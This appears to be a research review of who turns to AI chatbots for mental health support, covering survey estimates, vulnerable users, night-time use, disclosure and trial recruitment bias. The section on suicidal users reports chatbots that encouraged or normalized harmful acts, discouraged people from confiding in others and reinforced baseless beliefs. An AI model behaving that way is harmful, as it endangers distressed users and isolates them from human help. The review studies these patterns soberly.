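Outages are useful to study because users neither choose nor expect them. When a large chatbot fails for several hours, researchers could check whether crisis lines, nurse advice lines and other chatbots receive more contacts than they did during the same hours in previous weeks. A similar rise in countries where few people use the chatbot would suggest a cause other than the outage. Dividing the number of extra contacts by the number of support conversations the chatbot would normally have had in those hours gives an estimate of the share of people who switch when it is unavailable.

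A single three-hour chatbot outage would probably be too short to show whether more people contacted 988. At its September 2025 volume, 988 received about 930 contacts an hour, or 2,800 in three hours. Chance alone makes that total vary by about 50 in either direction, so researchers would struggle to detect fewer than about 100 extra contacts, and ordinary differences between nights would make it harder still. They would need to combine many outages, and even then, finding no increase would be ambiguous, because people might have waited for the chatbot to return, opened a different one or gone without help.

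The company could resolve some of this with its own records. Before any outage, it could invite a random sample of users to answer the PHQ-4 and questions about suicidal thoughts, age and whether they have someone to confide in. After an outage, it could ask the same people what they did, and check whether the most distressed users returned earlier or later than the others. It should study only accidental outages, because cutting off people in distress for research would be unethical.

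A staggered launch would give stronger evidence about openings. A company planning to add a free support feature could randomly choose which regions get it first and which get it six months later. Researchers would survey residents of both groups of regions, including people who never use the feature, then use the calculation from the invented chat above to find the number of marginal users and their average severity. Counting people with suicidal thoughts, minors and isolated adults in the same way would show whether the number of the most vulnerable users had risen, even if average severity had fallen.

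Oregon's lottery suggests three precautions for studying a launch. People who signed up on the first day seem to have increased their use of care more than the rest, so results from the first week could mislead. Only about half of the people surveyed responded, even after extra effort to reach some of them, and the most unwell may be the hardest to reach. The mail survey found no clear rise in emergency visits, so researchers would want hospital and helpline records as well as questionnaires.

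A launch staggered by region could no longer show what happens when people first get access to an AI helper, because people in the regions that get it later could use ChatGPT or Gemini throughout. It would instead measure what one more service adds.

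## Who turns to AI chatbots for support

For now, surveys are the main evidence on who turns to chatbots for support. In a typical survey, people report once whether they have used a chatbot this way and how they have been feeling. Their answers describe the current mix of users but can't identify those who wouldn't have sought support without a chatbot.

### Distressed people are more likely to use chatbots

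In November 2025 McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. The respondents came from a panel that the research organization RAND recruits through random samples of home addresses, so they should resemble the population better than volunteers from a website would. Of these respondents, 19.2% said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which corresponds to about 8 million people in that age group. Most of them did this only occasionally. About 8% of all respondents did it at least monthly, and about 1% daily or almost daily.

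Earlier in 2025, a survey by the same team put the share at 13.1% (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). The rise is too large to be chance alone, but the question's wording changed slightly, and the later version's mention of stress may have led some more respondents to answer yes.

McBain and colleagues found that 27.7% of young people who had discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of those who had not. The study did not measure symptoms, so having talked to a physician is its closest indicator of severity.

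In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Hadar Shoval and colleagues (2026) measured distress with a 21-question scale covering depression, anxiety and stress. Of 584 adults who already used generative AI, 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice. The share was 47.0% among those in severe distress, and distress was the main predictor of use. People who worry about rejection in close relationships were also more likely to use AI for support, but mostly because they were more distressed. People who dislike depending on others were less likely to use it than equally distressed people who don't mind, which suggests that chatbots don't remove every kind of reluctance to ask for help.

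In a survey of more than 2,000 students at the University of Bath, 25.1% had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past six months, and students with the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on one (Times Higher Education, *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help*, 2026).

These results show what share of distressed people use chatbots for support, not what share of users are distressed. Suppose 60 of Hadar Shoval's 584 participants had been in severe distress (an invented number). At a rate of 47.0%, about 28 of them would have used AI for support, out of roughly 171 users. Severely distressed people would then make up about a tenth of participants and a sixth of users, so they would be overrepresented among users even though most users would be less distressed.

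### Violence, hunger and loneliness

Vulnerable teenagers are also more likely to turn to chatbots for support. *AI and Teenagers*, by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, describes a survey of nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. A quarter had used an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The share was 38% among victims of serious violence, 44% among those who had committed it and 23% among other teenagers.

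The teenagers affected by violence had much worse mental health. More than half had self-harmed or thought about ending their lives in the past year, compared with 12% of those with no experience of violence. They also used every kind of online support more. About nine in ten had looked for help online, almost twice the rate among other teenagers. The gap was no larger for chatbots, so these figures give no evidence that chatbots attract them more strongly than other online help does.

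The largest survey, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026), covers 24,132 students in English schools and colleges, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, with an average age of 14. Only 2.7% (662 students) had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The researchers also asked about family circumstances, loneliness, bullying and self-harm, so their survey gives the most detailed picture of vulnerability. The table lists some characteristics that were associated with greater use.

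| Characteristic | Adjusted odds ratio for using AI for support |
|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 3.27 |
| Trans or gender diverse | 2.24 |
| Often short of food | 1.87 |
| Often lonely | 1.58 |
| Depression and anxiety score one standard deviation higher | 1.46 |
| Has ever self-harmed | 1.39 |

Use was rare in this sample, so these ratios are close to ratios of probabilities. In the researchers' model, they multiply when several characteristics apply to the same person. For a student who is often lonely, has self-harmed and scores two standard deviations above average for depression and anxiety, the odds are

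1.58 × 1.39 × 1.46² ≈ 4.7

times those of a similar student with none of these problems and an average score. If 2% of the second kind of student used AI for support, about 9% of the first kind would. Use is therefore much more common among vulnerable students, although most of them still did not report any.

Ethnicity was more strongly associated with AI use than any measure of symptoms was. Referrals from Asian patients also grew unusually fast at the English therapy services that introduced Limbic's chatbot. Asian students in the school survey were more likely than others to find AI helpful and to want additional support, so perhaps existing services suit them less well. Students who were occasionally bullied used AI more than those who never were, but the most frequently bullied students did not clearly use it more.

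### People with suicidal thoughts

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 American adults with more serious problems. Participants had to have used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and to report a recent mental health concern, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, a hospital stay or a diagnosed condition with symptoms or treatment. Some were severely ill. In the past year, 51.5% had wished they were dead or thought of killing themselves, and 10.4% had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Because everyone in the sample used chatbots, the survey can't show how common such use is among people with these problems.

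Three quarters of the participants found their conversations helpful often or very often. People with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others, but more reliance on the chatbot and more harmful behavior by it. The researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalized something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced a belief that had no basis. Of the people without active suicidal thoughts, 44.1% reported at least one of these, compared with 66.7% of people with them and 19 of the 21 recent inpatients. How often someone used a chatbot made no detectable difference.

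People who are more ill may raise riskier subjects, or they may remember and interpret the replies differently. If the first explanation is right, the same chatbot becomes more dangerous when it draws users who are more ill. However, the inpatient figure is based on only 21 people, and there is little other evidence on psychiatric inpatients.

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions, who considered chatbots useful for mild to moderate distress but inadequate for crises and trauma. But 56.9% of Varadarajan's participants said they frequently used AI to cope when they were acutely distressed. The samples differ, and people may also use chatbots late at night in ways they would advise against in an interview.

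Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year tended to prefer replies that offered crisis resources or handed the user over to a human. This preference was weaker among people with suicidal thoughts and almost absent among those with two or more signs of high risk. Referral to a crisis line is therefore least popular with the users who may need it most, which is consistent with some people not calling 988 because they worry about police and hospitals.

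### Why estimates run from 3% to over 30%

The two British surveys of teenagers cover similar ages, yet past-year use was 25% in one and 2.7% in the other. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports published figures ranging from 3% to 70%.

Question wording probably explains much of the gap between the British surveys. Okechukwu and colleagues asked students where they had gotten mental health support and listed AI among options ranging from information websites to specialist services. A student who had asked ChatGPT how to stop worrying about an exam might not have thought of that as mental health support. The researchers suspect this made their estimate conservative. Their students were also younger on average, and a quarter of those who agreed to take part never reached the question.

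In an Internet Matters survey of 1,000 British children, which Bodner and colleagues include in their review, 23% used AI for advice, 16% because they wanted a friend, and 3% for emotional help or therapy. The survey can therefore support an estimate near the bottom of the range or one close to the Youth Endowment Fund's, depending on which of these uses count as support.

The time frames also differ. McBain and colleagues asked whether people had ever used chatbots for support, which should give a higher number than asking about the past year or the past six months. But the time frame can't be the main explanation, because *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of the Americans aged 18 to 49 it surveyed reported such use more than once a week. Those respondents came from a commercial online panel.

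Some percentages leave out people who don't use AI at all. Hadar Shoval's 29.3% is a share of AI users. In a country where about half of adults use chatbots, as in the United States, it would correspond to roughly 14% of all adults, close to the 16% that KFF found. Publications can drop this distinction when they cite each other. Bodner and colleagues list a survey in which 49% of language-model users with a mental health condition used the models for support. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, reports what appears to be the same figure, but for people with mental health problems in general. Bodner and colleagues also estimate that 27% of AI users turn to AI for mental health support, but they base that number partly on KFF's survey, which counted all adults.

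Other low figures count conversations instead of people. Anthropic classified 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude as emotional. If someone has 100 conversations in a year and three are about a divorce, only 3% of their conversations are emotional, but a survey would still count them as someone who uses chatbots for support. The share of conversations could therefore be this low even if every user sought support a few times a year. The same caution applies to OpenAI's estimates from conversations.

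Estimates of use also depend on how researchers find respondents. Members of paid online panels spend time online by definition, and Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that 30–50% of responses to such surveys may come from bots. They calculated that use averaged 19% in five polls that verified respondents' identities and 35.8% in 14 others that did not verify them or did not report whether they had.

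The verified average depends heavily on one survey of 107 people, which found 47%. The other four results were 5%, 12%, 15% and 16%, which average 12%. The policy brief reports 28% use in what seems to be the same survey. Both figures could be right if 28% of the sample used AI and 47% of those users treated it as a therapist, which would be about 13% of the whole sample. The verified polls also differ from the others in wording and date, so verification alone doesn't explain the gap.

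The most trustworthy estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for support are probably KFF's 16% of American adults in the past year and McBain's 19.2% of young Americans ever, because both come from careful samples of the whole population. Estimates above 30%, such as the 37% of British adults in the poll behind Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, may be higher because the surveys asked broader questions or reached keener AI users. However, use is also growing quickly enough to make older estimates too low.

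### Does distress lead to use, or use to distress?

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 adults in spring 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, asking how often they used AI for any purpose. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, which is longer than the related PHQ-4 and runs from 0 to 27. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never did. The odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher among people who used AI at least daily. Distressed people may turn to chatbots for comfort, chatbots may make people more distressed, or something else may cause both.

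The researchers write that their results are consistent with AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher for depression than non-users, a slightly smaller difference than for once-a-day users. This is only weak evidence against heavier use causing more depression, because the two estimates are too imprecise to rank and any harm might level off with heavy use.

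A shared cause such as loneliness can create the entire link between depression and chatbot use. In the invented population below, half of lonely people are depressed and 40% use a chatbot for support. Among people who aren't lonely, 10% are depressed and 10% use one. Within each group, depression and chatbot use are unrelated.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 80 | 80 | 160 |
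| Depressed users | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Non-users | 120 | 720 | 840 |
| Depressed non-users | 60 | 72 | 132 |

Overall, 30% of users are depressed, compared with 16% of non-users, even though neither depression nor chatbot use affects the other. Age could create a similar link, since young people tend to use AI more and, in many surveys, report more distress.

Researchers can check for a shared cause if they have measured it. Okechukwu and colleagues adjusted for loneliness and school stage, and students with more depression and anxiety were still more likely to use AI, so those two factors probably don't fully explain the link. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age and social media use but not loneliness. Adjusting for a rough measure of loneliness would remove only part of its effect.

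In the American survey, personal use of AI was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. This could be because distressed people seek comfort from AI, or because personal conversations with it do harm. Among the Chinese university students in *Beyond Frequency*, overall AI use had no clear association with depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, but so did students who used it for writing help or programming, and the associations for writing help and programming were a little stronger. Academic pressure might explain these associations better than a search for comfort would.

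Part of the relationship almost certainly exists because distress leads people to use chatbots. Students who often went hungry used AI for support more, and chatbots don't cause families to run out of food. Most of Varadarajan's participants also described turning to a chatbot because they were already in intense distress. Still, a person who opens a chatbot because they feel bad can feel worse a month later because they used it.

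A cross-sectional survey, which measures everyone at a single point in time, can show whether chatbot users are on average more distressed than non-users and roughly how many are severely ill, but not why. To find the cause, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly change some people's access to chatbots.

Chatbots already have distressed users, so a developer deciding what a chatbot must handle today hardly needs to know whether distress leads people to use chatbots or chatbot use worsens distress. The distinction is more useful for predicting how distressed future users will be. If distress drives use, easier access may bring in more distressed people. If use worsens distress, existing users can become more distressed even if no one new joins them.

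### People with and without other care

A common assumption is that people use chatbots because they can't get a therapist. McBain's results suggest otherwise, since young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have used one. But only 21.1% of respondents had talked to a physician, so they made up a minority of chatbot users:

0.211 × 0.277 / 0.192 ≈ 0.30

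The other 70% of users had not discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months. Some may have had a therapist or school counselor, and others may have had problems that didn't need professional care.

Okechukwu and colleagues counted other kinds of help more broadly. Of the 662 students who had used AI for support, 92.1% had also received help elsewhere, including from family, friends and school, and 46.1% had used health or social services. The other 52 students had relied on AI alone. Of those who answered, 63.2% wanted more support than they had. For most of these students, chatbots seem to supplement other help without fully meeting their needs.

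Adult and student samples also show an overlap between using chatbots for support and receiving mental health treatment, but they exaggerate it. Of Varadarajan's participants, 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, but treatment for a diagnosed condition was one way to qualify for the survey. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 42 of 73 students who had used chatbots for their mental health were in treatment or had been in the past. The students were studying psychology, which may make people more willing to see a therapist.

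The reasons people give also suggest that lack of access only partly explains why they turn to AI. Among Varadarajan's participants, 62.4% used AI partly because they did not want to burden or worry another person, while 30.7% could not afford professional help and 29.2% could not get it soon enough. When they had to choose one main reason, 49.0% chose one to do with other people, such as fear of judgment, and 18.8% chose a barrier in the care system. For the first group, the main obstacle is the social consequences of telling someone, which having a therapist or a loving family doesn't remove.

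Youth Endowment Fund researchers said that teenagers without in-person professional help made disproportionate use of online support, according to NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). They were referring to all online resources, so the finding may not hold for chatbots. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a survey of Saudi women, found that those who used AI more for mental health information were less inclined to seek professional help, but it can't show which came first.

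These findings may be compatible. People who are more severely ill are more likely both to see a doctor and to use a chatbot, so chatbot use can be more common among people who see a doctor even if, among equally ill people, it is more common among those who don't. Testing this would require comparing people with the same symptoms who do and don't receive care, which McBain and colleagues couldn't do because they had no measure of symptoms.

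Current evidence suggests that the typical user has another source of help, though often not a professional one. People who have only a chatbot seem to be a small minority. In the English survey, 7.9% relied on AI alone, but if the same share of the 8 million young American users did so, that would be about 650,000 people.

Many users keep their chatbot use secret, which also limits how much other care protects them. A therapist can't correct a chatbot's bad advice without knowing that the patient received it. In McBain's survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody that they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of the 42 psychology students with experience of treatment, 35 had not told their therapist or counselor.

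## How constant availability changes the way people use help

Someone with a therapist, close friends and a family doctor may still ask for help differently once a chatbot is always available. They might raise a worry on the day it starts instead of saving it for their next therapy appointment, return to it three times that night, and admit things they would never tell the therapist. So even if a service's users stay the same, their conversations can become more frequent, longer, more serious or later at night.

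A change in how often some people use a service can greatly increase its share of high-risk conversations, even if its users stay the same. In a hypothetical service with 100 users, 10 have suicidal thoughts. If everyone has 5 conversations a month, these 10 people account for 50 of the 500 conversations, or 10%. If they start having 20 each while everyone else still has 5, they account for four times as many conversations, 200 of 650, or 31%.

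### Weekly users and heavy users

Real users with suicidal thoughts seem to use chatbots more intensively. In October 2025, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 about how often they used AI tools to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. Of these, 638 (35.3%) did so on at least one day in a typical week. Two thirds of the 638 used AI this way on only one or two days a week, and nearly three quarters spent half an hour or less on those days.

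The researchers classed 99 people (5.5% of the sample) as heavy users. These people used AI for mental health every day for any length of time, on five or six days a week for at least 30 minutes a day, or on three or four days a week for at least an hour a day. The paper describes them as regularly spending hours on such conversations, but the definition includes someone who chats for five minutes every day, and only 64 respondents reported more than an hour a day.

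People who scored 6 or more on the PHQ-4 had 1.71 times the adjusted odds of weekly AI use (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.15). People who had suicidal thoughts in the past year had almost the same odds of weekly use as those who didn't (ratio 1.03), but 2.42 times the odds of heavy use (1.49 to 3.95). These last two ratios are adjusted for depression and anxiety, so they compare people with similar symptoms. A survey that measures only whether people use chatbots would miss the association between suicidal thoughts and heavy use.

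Having nobody to confide in was not clearly associated with either kind of use.

The invitation to the commercial panel described a survey about seeking help for mental health, which may have attracted people with personal experience of seeking help. About 70% of respondents had seen a mental health professional at some point. A one-time survey like this can't show whether suicidal thoughts came before or after heavy use. The group of heavy users was also small.

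Evidence that people ask for help earlier is less direct. Among the high-risk chatbot users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues, 27.7% said they had turned to AI partly because they did not think their concern was serious enough for a professional. Some of them may have raised a problem before it got worse, but others may have underestimated how serious it was, since about half of the sample had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

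### Conversations at night

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) states that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the US happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time. The share would be similar if people chatted at a constant rate around the clock. In that case, 62.5% of conversations would fall outside those hours, or 73% if weekends also counted as outside clinic hours, which OpenAI does not specify. People sleep through part of this time, so they probably do use ChatGPT heavily when they are awake and clinics are closed, but the figure does not distinguish early evening from the middle of the night.

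*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) analyzed over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. About 4% concerned emotional well-being and 11% concerned symptoms. Both were more common in the evening and at night than in the morning. The comparison appears to use shares of conversations, so part of the rise may only reflect people doing less medical paperwork and academic research at night. The researchers also note that people's moods tend to worsen over the day and that evenings leave more time to think.

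People also ask about health during the day. *It's About Time* (2025) covers 37.5 million Copilot conversations on all topics from January to September 2025. According to Microsoft's summary of the paper, health was the most common topic on phones at every time of day.

Neither company measured how ill its users were. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, did so by asking 766 people to donate their chat histories and fill in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire related to the PHQ-4. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the other 571. These six hours are a quarter of the day, so both groups used ChatGPT less at night than at other times. If every participant had the same number of conversations, the share of late-night use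 that came from people with at least moderate symptoms would be

(195 × 0.142) / (195 × 0.142 + 571 × 0.097) ≈ 0.33

These people made up about a quarter of the participants. A user at 2 a.m. is therefore somewhat more likely to be depressed than a user at 2 p.m., but two thirds of late-night use came from people with milder symptoms or none. The researchers could not tell whether insomnia, loneliness, shift work or something else kept people awake. Most of the mothers surveyed for *Beyond Judgment* (2026), however, did not use a chatbot for company while looking after a baby at night.

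Night-time use may be riskier even when the user is no more ill than a daytime user. Suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., according to research cited in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). Clinics are closed then, and most friends are asleep. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 US adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis, and 32% said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time. Some of them had a regular therapist. Most chatbot users have another source of help, but it protects them less if they can't reach it until morning.

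Crisis lines answer at night, but none of the 53 respondents reported contacting one after their conversation, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One person grew frustrated with these suggestions and went to sleep. The survey was small and recruited people because they had used AI in a crisis, so it doesn't show that such referrals never work. But a chatbot that only tells people to call their therapist or a helpline may leave some of them alone for several hours. Another respondent described the chatbot as a bridge that calmed them enough to call their therapist in the morning.

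### Assigned time and chosen time

In spring 2025, OpenAI and MIT published a four-week trial of how regular conversations with ChatGPT affect people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

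The trial's best-known result is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for how they had started. This result does not come from random assignment, because the researchers assigned only the five-minute minimum and participants chose whether to spend longer. Average daily use was 5.3 minutes and ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28 between participants. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer, and adjusting for their loneliness on the first day doesn't account for that.

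The conditions the researchers assigned had small effects. At equal time spent, people assigned personal topics were about 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people who could discuss anything, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Voice led people to chat longer, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, compared with 4.4 for text. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who chatted for the same time. But comparing people at equal times leaves out any harm or benefit from the extra time people spent using voice.

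The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether five minutes a day makes people more or less lonely. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but holidays or the season could explain both changes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) includes the missing comparison, with participants either chatting with Replika or playing word games for 21 days. However, the Replika group had instructions to avoid disclosing sensitive information, which rules out many of the conversations that might help or harm a distressed person.

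Choosing a chatbot rather than being assigned one can affect how people respond to it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. High satisfaction among people who prefer chatbots may therefore not extend to people who turn to one because no friend is awake.

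Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues also used data from what appears to be the OpenAI and MIT trial, and found that daily conversations shifted preferences from people toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. These are stated preferences, and people may not act on them. If they do, someone who uses a chatbot on a few nights when nobody else is available could start using it habitually.

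Evidence about longer use comes from people who chose to use chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots and described their relationship with them, the number who mentioned some form of companionship rose from 173 in the first survey to 217 in the second. People who used the service more intensively at first tended to confide in it more a year later, which is consistent with use becoming more personal over time.

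Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives the estimated effect on well-being that runs through lost human contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose intensity of use is one standard deviation above average would thus score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being by this route. The researchers measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people may have lost contact with friends first and turned to the chatbot afterward. The purpose of use may also matter. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), another study of Character.AI users, more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being.

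### What people tell a machine

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants expected an AI to be less judgmental than a human listener but also less supportive, and the difference in expected judgment was larger. They also expected the AI to keep what they said more confidential than a human would.

Many users say they act on this expectation. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) reports a field study of a system meant to encourage healthier habits. Participants told it about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative, and said they would normally be less comfortable sharing these things with people. An autistic participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) felt safer telling an AI some things because other people judged them for oversharing. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost everyone interviewed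 said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. But some held back for privacy reasons, and a few refused to use voice because they thought they would get absorbed and say too much.

Interviews can't show how much more people disclose, or whether they would have told a person eventually. The OpenAI and MIT trial provides some experimental evidence. Participants randomly assigned to type revealed more about themselves than those assigned to speak, and because assignment was random, the difference came from how they communicated rather than who they were. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private when others are nearby.

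*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) draws on lab experiments that compared disclosure to people and machines directly, by having the same participants answer the same questions from a human, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant. The largest experiment had 61 participants and asked about subjects such as relationships, work-life balance and health. People may be far more reluctant to tell a stranger about a suicide plan than about their working hours, so results on everyday subjects may understate the difference for the most serious ones.

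When people are more open with a service, its users look more ill. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have suicidal thoughts, and 10 of them would tell a counselor while 30 would tell a chatbot. The chatbot's records would contain three times as many reports of suicidal thoughts as the counselor's, although both served the same 1,000 people. A company that compared the two might wrongly conclude that its chatbot attracted more severe cases or made people suicidal. Openness may also explain part of the difference between people who write to crisis lines and people who phone them.

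People who disclose more to a chatbot are not necessarily referred to professional help more often. In the donated ChatGPT histories, people with at least moderate depressive symptoms sought support in 11.3% of a selected set of conversations, compared with 5.3% for the other participants. Yet ChatGPT suggested professional help about equally often to both groups in conversations about health (16.9% and 16.0%). Sehgal and colleagues also tried to identify the more depressed group from wording alone. Only 34% of the people their best model flagged were in that group, barely more than the 25% expected from picking participants at random. A chatbot may therefore receive more disclosures and still be unable to identify who is most ill.

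### In place of human help or alongside it

Telehealth researchers could use insurance claims to check whether telehealth replaced other visits, but studies of chatbots mostly have to rely on what users remember. Ueda and colleagues' survey included 511 people who used AI for mental health and had ever seen a professional. The researchers asked them whether their visits had changed since they began using AI.

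| | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Now seeing a professional | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Of the 145 people behind the 28.4%, 118 were no longer in treatment, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that AI replaced therapy. Therapy often ends for ordinary reasons, and someone who had finished a planned course would truthfully say that they went less often. People who don't use AI weren't asked the same question, so nobody can tell how many of the 145 would have cut back anyway.

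Among people still in treatment, more had increased their visits than reduced them. This doesn't show whether people are replacing therapy with AI either, because anyone who left therapy for a chatbot would be in the third row. The heavy users may include both people who replaced a therapist with AI and people who turned to AI after losing their therapist.

Few respondents appeared to have stopped turning to other people for help. About 60% said they usually turned to family, 58% to friends and 19% to generative AI tools. Overall, respondents rated professionals well above AI, although heavy users rated the two about equally.

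A conversation with a chatbot can also lead to human help. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 20% sought professional care after the conversation, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. The survey had no comparison group, and most respondents were satisfied with the AI they had used, so these numbers probably overstate the benefits of chatbots. Still, they show that a conversation can replace a call to a friend at night and also lead to a therapy session later.

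A chatbot's recommendations may affect whether people turn to others for help. In the study by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). The advice may not be the cause, since participants who had someone to contact may have prompted the suggestion by mentioning that person. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Participants whose chatbot acted like a therapist or encouraged them to keep talking were more likely to use it in place of human support.

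Some users have little human help for AI to replace. In Ueda's survey, 13.1% of all respondents said they usually turned to no one, and 40.1% of Varadarajan's participants said they turned to AI partly because they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Others knew people who would have listened, but didn't confide in them because they wanted to protect them. If AI replaced human help for these users, they would lose conversations they had not yet had, which a survey about past visits can't detect.

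## How trial volunteers differ from the people who come after release

A chatbot makes it easier to seek help, but taking part in a trial of that chatbot requires much more effort than simply using it. Volunteers have to notice an advertisement, read a consent form, answer screening questions and fill in the same questionnaires several times. Marginal users, who seek help only because it takes so little effort, are probably among the least likely to do all that. An accurate measurement of a chatbot's effect on volunteers can therefore mislead a developer about the people who will use it after release.

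### From the advertisement to the last questionnaire

Chatbot trials mostly recruit online, so they miss people who never see the advertisement or don't think it applies to them. Someone who mentions three sleepless weeks while asking for help with a cover letter might ignore an ad about depression. Willingness to take part may explain less of the difference between volunteers and later users. *Factors Influencing Community Participation in Internet Interventions Compared With Research Trials* (Batterham, Gulliver and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,094 Australian adults and found them about as willing to join a trial of an online mental health program (44%) as to use one (42%). Trust in the organization was the most important factor in both cases. But the questions were hypothetical, and only 17% of respondents had ever taken part in a research trial.

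Many people who want help do not consent to join a trial. For *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* (2026), researchers screened 2,161 people on London waiting lists for talking therapy and invited 625 of them to a trial of the chatbot Wysa. Only 99 consented. The trial began with 76 people and lost 30 of them. Those who consent know that researchers may look at their data, which could make them more guarded than they would be using a chatbot alone at night.

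For minors, consent usually involves a parent. The plan for a trial of the chatbot Woebot with 13- to 17-year-olds, *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, required a family member who could discuss safety planning if the teenager became suicidal. A teenager who hides their chatbot use from their family would struggle to join, yet most of the young users in McBain's survey had told nobody about their use.

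Trials usually exclude people below a minimum symptom score, because people without symptoms can't improve much, and some also exclude people above a maximum. The minimum also tends to select people when their symptoms are worse than usual. Symptoms go up and down, so a group chosen for high scores this week will usually have lower scores next month, even without treatment.

Researchers then exclude people for specific risks, most often suicidal intent, psychosis or bipolar disorder. People with these risks are likely to use a chatbot once it is released. According to Neuroscience News, students with severe depression, severe anxiety or active suicidality are about twice as likely as others to use AI for psychological support. Combining many trials doesn't make up for these exclusions. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a review of chatbot trials, also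 left out people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders.

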